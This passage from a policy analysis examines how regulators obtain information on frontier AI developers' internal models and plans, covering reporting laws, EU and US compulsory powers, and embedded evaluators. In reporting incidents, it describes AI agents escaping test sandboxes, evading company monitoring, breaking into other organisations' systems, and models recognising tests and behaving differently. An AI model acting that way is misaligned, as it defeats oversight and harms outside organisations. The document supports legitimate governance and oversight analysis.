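The statute does not list what a summary must contain. Kwon and Casper observe that receiving a summary gives the Office no right to the underlying test results, methods or incident logs, and that the law sets up no independent check of the summary's accuracy. Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The Office or the Attorney General can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

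The public cannot easily tell whether the system is working. On a three-month schedule, the first internal-use summaries would have been due in the spring of 2026, but California exempts them from its public records law and does not require the Office to say who has filed. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, but the report need not cover the summaries. Outsiders would not know whether a developer's summary was careful or empty unless someone at the Office or the company told them.

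Reports can also fall behind what a company is using. Even with Anthropic's 14-day wait, a model that finished training the day after the company filed its summary could be used to develop its successors for about eleven weeks before the next summary was due. Kwon and Casper give a similar example, in which a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the January assessment may describe a system quite different from the one staff are using.

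SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively". The framework must state the criteria that trigger an update, but the developer sets those criteria. An official can learn from the framework how the company will make decisions, and so which questions to ask, but not when the next decision is due.

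New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same provisions as California's law, including regular confidential summaries of risk from internal use. It also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that under other laws, officials need information about a company's training compute to establish that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until they have done so. Registration solves this problem in New York, but California has no register and has to work out for itself who should be filing.

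The register lists companies, not their models, so it reveals little about a developer's plans once that developer is listed. New York's law also applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This hardly affects products on general sale, but the law might not cover a model used only by staff in San Francisco. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. However, California protects employees who report concerns about such risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for them, which may matter more than a shorter deadline when a developer's summary leaves something out.

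Illinois has joined them with SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, describes the three state laws as having common requirements, and the company wants Congress to build on them. This suggests that developers can use much of the same material for all three. It is weaker evidence about what Illinois officials will receive on internal models, because the proposal compares the laws' general approach, not the contents of the filings they require.

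### The federal drafts

Congress may replace these state duties with a national one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require CAISI, in the Commerce Department, to set up a confidential channel within 180 days. Large frontier developers could use the channel to report catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including models they had deployed only internally.

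The draft requires a developer to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its transparency section does not require developers to report the risk from internal use, and sets no interval for doing so. Only officials with a specific need to know would have access to the reports, although state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. Developers would have to publish a report on each model by the time they deployed it, which the draft defines as making it available to a third party.

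CAISI might learn more from the draft's audits. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, licensed private auditors would examine each large developer twice a year and send CAISI their reports. The auditors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would probably come across a developer's plans for its next model, but their job would be to check compliance and the handling of risk, not to report its schedule. The transparency section would expire three years after enactment, and developers would have up to a year to publish their first frameworks, so it might operate for only two years.

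*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with several colleagues. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company planning its first run of that size would not be covered until the run began.

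The bill's duties depend on a developer's size and include model cards (published descriptions of a model), independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a duty to give early notice of a training run, though an official with that power would have good reason to want it.

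The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an industry conference on 17 September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be recombined into one bill in time for a possible floor vote in December. Senators had their own proposals. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate then left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

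A federal law could leave officials with less information than they have now. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress did that and kept the June draft's wording, a voluntary channel would replace developers' regular duty to summarise the risk from internal use.

### What a useful report would contain

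The laws largely let developers decide what to write. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with a list of four categories of questions about internally deployed models. Existing duties cover some parts of the list more than others.

| Category | Examples of what they would ask | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to released models, share of internal inference | EU Model Report, at release, for capabilities in general |
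| Usage | Tasks, length of unsupervised work, share of training-code changes that an expert reviews | EU Model Report, at release, for use in building and testing models |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests of safeguards, tests for misalignment | California and New York frameworks, EU Framework and Model Report |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how staff raise concerns | California and New York frameworks, EU Framework |

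The most interesting of these to an estimator is the share of internal inference, meaning the proportion of the company's own inference that goes to internally deployed models. A developer would measure it in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens and average it over the month before the report. A sharp rise might mean that staff had begun to rely on a powerful new model, or that the company was automating more of its research. The European, Californian and New York duties don't specifically require this figure.

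The measure has two flaws. First, Charnock and colleagues explain it by contrasting internally deployed models with public ones, but their wider definition also includes some public models, so a developer could put the same model on either side of the ratio. Second, the measure gives only a share, and a public body would also need the total. If a company doubled its internal inference from 10,000 chips to 20,000 and the internally deployed models' share stayed at 75 per cent, the number of chips those models use would rise from 7,500 to 15,000, but the reported figure would not change.

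Two American proposals address the same activity. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers report confidentially each quarter on how far they had automated their AI research. The reports would include the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that people had checked. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days, as American listed companies must do for major events. OpenAI suggests that developers share with CAISI their measurements of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up AI development, and that independent assessors check them. It concedes that policymakers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this.

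ARI's four-day rule is a sensible answer to stale quarterly reports, and it would work just as well for plans. But as written, it would apply only to changes in automation that had already happened, so a company could move a training run by two months without filing anything.

Developers worry that answering several of these questions, especially those about compute, would help rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose delayed, summarised or confidential reporting, depending on the item. A company could tell regulators at once how an internal model is related to its products, and tell the public after a short delay. It could publish its use of compute as a summary or an index. If even that would reveal too much, it could give the actual figures to outside assessors under non-disclosure agreements or to regulators in non-public reports. To limit the work of reporting, Charnock and colleagues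 suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly.

This deals fairly well with the worry about rivals, provided the public body can keep the information confidential. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, it does not resolve the worry about regulators, because a company whose safeguards look weak in a confidential report has still shown them to the officials who might act. The confidential version also has to give real units, because an index would be of little use for estimates. If a company's compute index rose from 100 to 180 over a quarter, an official would know that its compute had grown by 80 per cent but not whether it could now train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²⁷.

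It is harder to ensure that reports are accurate. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the company's systems, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That argument is stronger for the frameworks that companies must publish than for the confidential summaries, because only the officials who have read a summary can notice that it was wrong, and they may be few.

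Even complete and honest answers would describe only the present, because the questions cover what internal models can do and how staff use them, not what the company will train next. To estimate a plan, a public body would also need the expected start date of each large training run, a range for its compute, and the date when staff might begin using the model, with prompt corrections if any of these changed. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have covered some of this. Of the duties now in law, only the EU's require any information about the future.

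| Duty | What triggers it | Who receives it | How often | Does it look ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Commerce Department, in confidence | Quarterly | Yes, six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, or the provider knows it will | European Commission, which publishes a list of models | Once per model | Yes, but only to the crossing of the threshold |
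| EU Code, Framework | Signing the Code and having a model with systemic risk | AI Office | On adoption, with a review at least yearly | Yes, estimated dates for the next risk tier |
| EU Code, Model Report | Placing a model on the market | AI Office | At release, then after material changes | Only to the model's expected use |
| California SB 53, summaries | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, as a large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | No |
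| New York RAISE Act, summaries (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Quarterly | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft), internal-risk channel | The developer's choice | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | No interval set | No |

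## When a public body can demand documents or inspect

When a developer files a report, it answers questions that lawmakers set in advance, and an official who finds an answer vague may have to wait three months for the next report. A compulsory power, which lets a public body demand documents, answers or access, allows the official to follow up as soon as the first answer arrives. If a developer reported that its staff's use of unreleased models had doubled in a quarter, the official could ask which model accounts for the rise, which chips it runs on and what the company has scheduled for those chips next. The schedule would reveal a plan that no reporting duty now in force requires the developer to disclose.

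OpenAI and Anthropic first briefed the European Commission in July 2026 about models that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and they later filed incident reports. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that these reports still gave her no overall picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. On 6 November, more than three months after the first briefing, the Commission's AI Office went back to both companies to ask two basic questions, how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

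### From a question to a fine in Brussels

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not investigate them, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Commission starts with a request for information under Article 91, which can cover the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal briefing.

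Because its requests must relate to compliance, the Commission cannot demand a training schedule out of general interest. But the Act obliges providers to assess the systemic risks of their most capable models, and signatories of the Code of Practice do this partly by estimating when their models will reach the next risk tier. The Commission could ask for the analysis behind one of these estimates, which would presumably include assumptions about future training runs. This looks like the Act's most promising route to a developer's plans, although the Commission has given no public sign of trying it.

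If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluation needs a finished or nearly finished model, so it can help estimate a release but comes too late to help estimate the training run. Interviews could reveal plans further ahead, because engineers know what they are preparing. The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

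A public body with a legal right to inspect a model may still not get access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026, before the Commission's powers applied, it had met Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting to test it. The EU later got access, months late and after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The threat of a fine does little to secure access if the developer's own government forbids it to comply.

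Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or take a model off the European market. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall has little effect on a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

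Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring an Article 91 request, answering one misleadingly or refusing access under Article 92. A developer that lied to hide a plan would therefore be taking a real risk, provided the Commission had asked about the plan.

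### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests that week, so the earlier date is more likely.

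The AI Office sent one set of questions about safety and security, asking how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent another set, about copyright and training data summaries, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. None of the questions, as publicly described, is about future training or chip purchases.

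It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes Article 91 requests as legally binding, but Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built on models, Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. A request by formal decision is stricter. If the same distinction holds for models, the first recipients may have had more freedom to refuse than the press coverage suggested. Virkkunen says the companies answered, so the question has not mattered yet.

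In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. It considered their voluntary accounts inadequate, according to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* summarises. When the further questions followed on 6 November, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to the requests it had sent in August, nearly eleven weeks earlier. The 29-day training run calculated earlier could have been completed twice in that time. The Commission has not announced any breach or fine.

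Lawyers and politicians also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say that its rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. That reading would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not help much with plans, because a training run that has not begun has not yet affected the market. The Commission would do better to ask about a provider's plans using the duties that the provider already has for models on sale.

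### American powers that could reach a plan

No US federal agency has a power designed to obtain AI developers' plans, but several older powers would cover them. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order a company to answer written questions about its business, even if the FTC does not suspect it of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships. It asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons for them, decisions about new product releases, and information on competition for the resources that AI development needs. The companies had 45 days to respond.

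These questions are close to what an estimator would want, since a cloud agreement may state how much computing a developer has promised to buy. But the process is slow. FTC staff published their report on the partnerships in January 2025, a year after the orders, when the plans of early 2024 were out of date. Section 6(b) also lets the FTC require annual reports. In the 1970s the FTC used it to collect yearly figures from about 450 large manufacturers on each line of their business. The companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. That is a precedent for requiring yearly reports on compute, though quarterly reports would suit AI better.

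A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony on any subject Congress might legislate on, including training plans. If a company refuses, the committee has to seek a contempt vote and perhaps go to court, which can take longer than the plan stays secret. Developers would also have more reason to fear publicity from a committee than from an agency, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a member could read a developer's schedule aloud in a debate.

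The Defense Production Act is the law best suited to obtaining developers' plans. The Commerce Department used it for a compulsory survey in January 2024, and the Act makes wilful refusal to answer a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The power comes from the Act, so it remained when President Trump revoked the executive order, although Congress has to renew the Act periodically. Commerce could ask again about planned training runs and clusters without a new law. It would have to show that national defence needed the answers. That is plausible for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but harder to argue for one that gives bad medical advice.

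Court discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit demands evidence from the other and from outsiders, can reach almost any relevant document. A public body can use it only once it is in a lawsuit, and judges often restrict what each side may do with the other's business secrets. An attorney general who obtained a training schedule this way might not be allowed to pass it to a colleague who makes estimates. AI developers can use discovery too. During its case against Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed advocacy groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had supported California's SB 53. An Encode lawyer says that OpenAI demanded his communications with lawmakers about the bill, and calls this intimidation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI replied that it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.

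### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

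The demands ran to 50 pages and covered records of security failures, safeguards, privacy policies and promotional material, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. By late October the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other, unnamed companies. Much of this detail comes from the news site Axios and its unnamed sources, because the FTC has said little in public.

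The investigation could reveal differences between what companies told customers and what their staff knew. Plans would matter where they bear on a public promise. If a company advertised that it tests every model thoroughly before release, a release schedule that left no time for the tests would be evidence against it. FTC investigators may therefore see schedules, but they have no reason to use them to estimate next year's compute.

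### California's subpoena and lawsuit

State attorneys general can subpoena documents on a wide range of subjects. In June 2026, 42 of them jointly subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including advertising, health data, its deep learning models and company policies, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a separate investigation in September into the attack on Hugging Face and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. He alleges in the complaint that the company had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has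 engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. No court has tested either account. If Bonta's is right, OpenAI held off a compulsory demand for nearly seven weeks by sending mostly public material.

The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000,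 a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the injunction the state also seeks is a greater threat to the company because it could change how OpenAI tests models.

The injunction also makes the case useful to an estimator, because a judge deciding whether the public needs protection from future tests may want to know what tests OpenAI intends to run, on which models and under what safeguards. Bonta's lawyers could ask in discovery for those plans, incident logs and records of who decided to continue testing. OpenAI would probably object that plans for unreleased models go beyond the dispute, and the plans could be out of date before that objection is resolved.

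### What officials do not know to ask

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It came up in Australia's parliament in October. No Australian official had used a power to demand the facts, and none had reason to before 10 September, because the government did not know that anything had happened.

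At least ten weeks therefore passed between the access and the notice. For part of that time OpenAI did not know either, and a public body cannot get facts from a company that does not have them. Virkkunen complained in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. After OpenAI found out, it took at least ten days, and possibly more than five weeks, to tell the government. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have cut this delay to three days. A routine demand might not have helped at all. If an official had asked on 1 September for a list of all known incidents and allowed two weeks for the reply, the answer could have arrived on 15 September, five days after OpenAI volunteered the news. A change to a training schedule poses the same difficulty, because an official who does not know that the date has moved has no reason to ask about it.

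Employees can fill some of these gaps. Staff can report breaches confidentially through the AI Office's reporting tool, and EU law protects them from retaliation, although an engineer with an American contract in San Francisco could not count on that protection. A tip can be useful even without documents, because if an employee says that a particular file exists, an official with a compulsory power can demand it. A similar tip could have prompted the OBR to ask about the spending pressures that the Treasury kept from it in 2024.

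American whistleblower protection covers danger and wrongdoing much better than it covers plans. SB 53's specific protections apply to employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who schedule chips and negotiate with cloud companies probably know most about the next training run, but they may fall outside that group. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who reveals a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A large training run is usually legal, so an employee who passed on its date simply because they thought the government ought to know would be taking a serious risk.

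Now that Anthropic is a listed company, federal law also protects its staff if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. If the prospectus had given a false date for the next run, an employee who knew it was false could have reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission with much better protection.

### Objections to compulsion in American law

An American developer could argue that a demand for its plans violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts have not been very receptive to this argument when the demand is for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order that required salt producers to file reports. The Court said that an agency may demand information if it has the authority to do so, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant, and that the agency could even act out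 of "official curiosity". A company can still ask a judge to narrow a demand, and a request for every document about future models would probably be too broad. A request for the planned start date and compute of each run above 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to defend.

An American public body could demand a document, such as a training schedule, more easily than it could inspect a developer's offices. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although they can get one without evidence of a specific violation. Industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing, are an exception, but frontier AI has no such history.

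The First Amendment raises a different problem because it limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours blocked a state law that required online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the state was making companies express opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could say the same about a duty to estimate the risk of catastrophe from its next model. The usual reply is that governments already compel businesses to report facts for tax, accounting and many other purposes, which is convincing for start dates and chip numbers but weaker for estimates of danger. A public body would therefore be on safer legal ground if it demanded the figures and estimated the risk itself, as CBO does.

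Trade secrecy is the objection developers care about most, but it rarely entitles them to refuse. A company generally has to give an agency the secret and can then insist that the agency protect it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed them after promising confidentiality. The FTC's statute forbids it to publish trade secrets, and federal officials who disclose them without authority commit a crime.

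These rules give a developer a remedy against a careless official but very little protection against a foreign intelligence service, as CBO's 2025 breach suggests. A public body can reduce the risk of theft by asking only for dates and compute. The model's design and training methods, which a rival would most want to steal, can then stay with the company.

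## Access by agreement: government institutes and evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also give outsiders access voluntarily. This avoids a court dispute over relevance, and the outsiders may see more than a subpoena would get them. But the developer has a large say in who comes, what they look at and what they may publish. Government institutes have tested unreleased models by agreement since 2024, and private evaluators began working inside the companies' offices in 2026.

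### What the government institutes receive

In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let it test the companies' models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. That autumn it ran its first joint test with its British counterpart, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model on biology, cyberattacks and software, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The model completed 36 per cent of the apprentice-level cyber tasks. Anthropic released it in October, and the American institute published the results in November.

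Testers working under these terms know that a release is coming and have a good idea of what the model can do. Few public bodies get such direct evidence about an unpublished plan, though the evidence concerns only the plan's last stage.

The agreements have since led to work on products as well as models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's team used that access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two security weaknesses. The British institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse. All of this work concerned things OpenAI had already built, and testing them gives an institute no particular reason to see a training schedule or a compute budget.

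Testing a finished model does not show how its developer divides its computing resources, which was the subject of a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised the American institute early access to the company's next frontier model and repeated a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, had claimed that it was not keeping that pledge. To settle the dispute, somebody would have had to establish how much of OpenAI's computing was going to safety work.

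UK AISI has considered testing models at intervals throughout their lives, including during training if a model overtakes the best existing ones on general benchmarks. To arrange a test during training, the institute would have to know that a run was under way and roughly how far it had got, so the company would have to disclose part of its training schedule, although only after the run had begun.

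### Six days at OpenAI

Even an early test of a model does not cover how the company uses and monitors it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the risk from internal use may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents, can look at how the company uses the model.

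*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer to March 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The exercise exposed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

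After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate how the OpenAI models involved had behaved. During an internal test, the models had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and evaded the company's monitoring.

The company first gave the three researchers two days on site. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents'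 work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The missing transcripts resemble the £9.5 billion of spending pressures that the Treasury kept from the OBR. The researchers noticed within weeks that transcripts were missing because they were working with the data and could ask follow-up questions. An official who had only been sent the same files might well have accepted them as complete.

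OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they admitted that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This suggests that a company can influence a report without vetoing any of it.

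METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI at about the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. The summary described a system that OpenAI had been expanding since July.

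### The September promises

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its rivals did. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman replied by pledging that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said within days that these evaluators should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

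At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the participating companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page document includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". A company could satisfy it with a shallow review, and the accord gives officials no right to read the results.

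The evaluators had set out their own conditions that month in a public letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that asked for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The companies were slower to agree than their public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, partly because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

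### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, desks and access to its internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has told its staff they may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

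METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

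Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also has an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. Anthropic was still working out the details of such an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

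Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, criticises the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Another difference is that a bank examiner works for and reports to a public authority, while METR's staff work for a non-profit that Anthropic chose to invite.

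### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company gave each of four organisations a different task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, in training, in tests and in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. It can see relevant code, data and results from training, and can query intermediate versions of models. But OpenAI agrees in advance which claims, models and periods the team may examine, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

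Transluce, another non-profit, has a six-week pilot due to start in early December. Its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

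| Arrangement | Duration | Team | What they can use | What the company provides | Who may redact | Can they mention a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Six days over three visits | Three | Transcripts and answers from staff | Visits to its offices | OpenAI | Yes, in general terms |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | 21 July to 11 August | Two | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Devices that stay on site | OpenAI | No |
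| METR at Anthropic | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Six | Roughly what internal risk teams can use | Laptops and office space | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can dispute it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Six | Selected models, code, training data and approved staff | Tools and computing | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with its effect on the conclusions |
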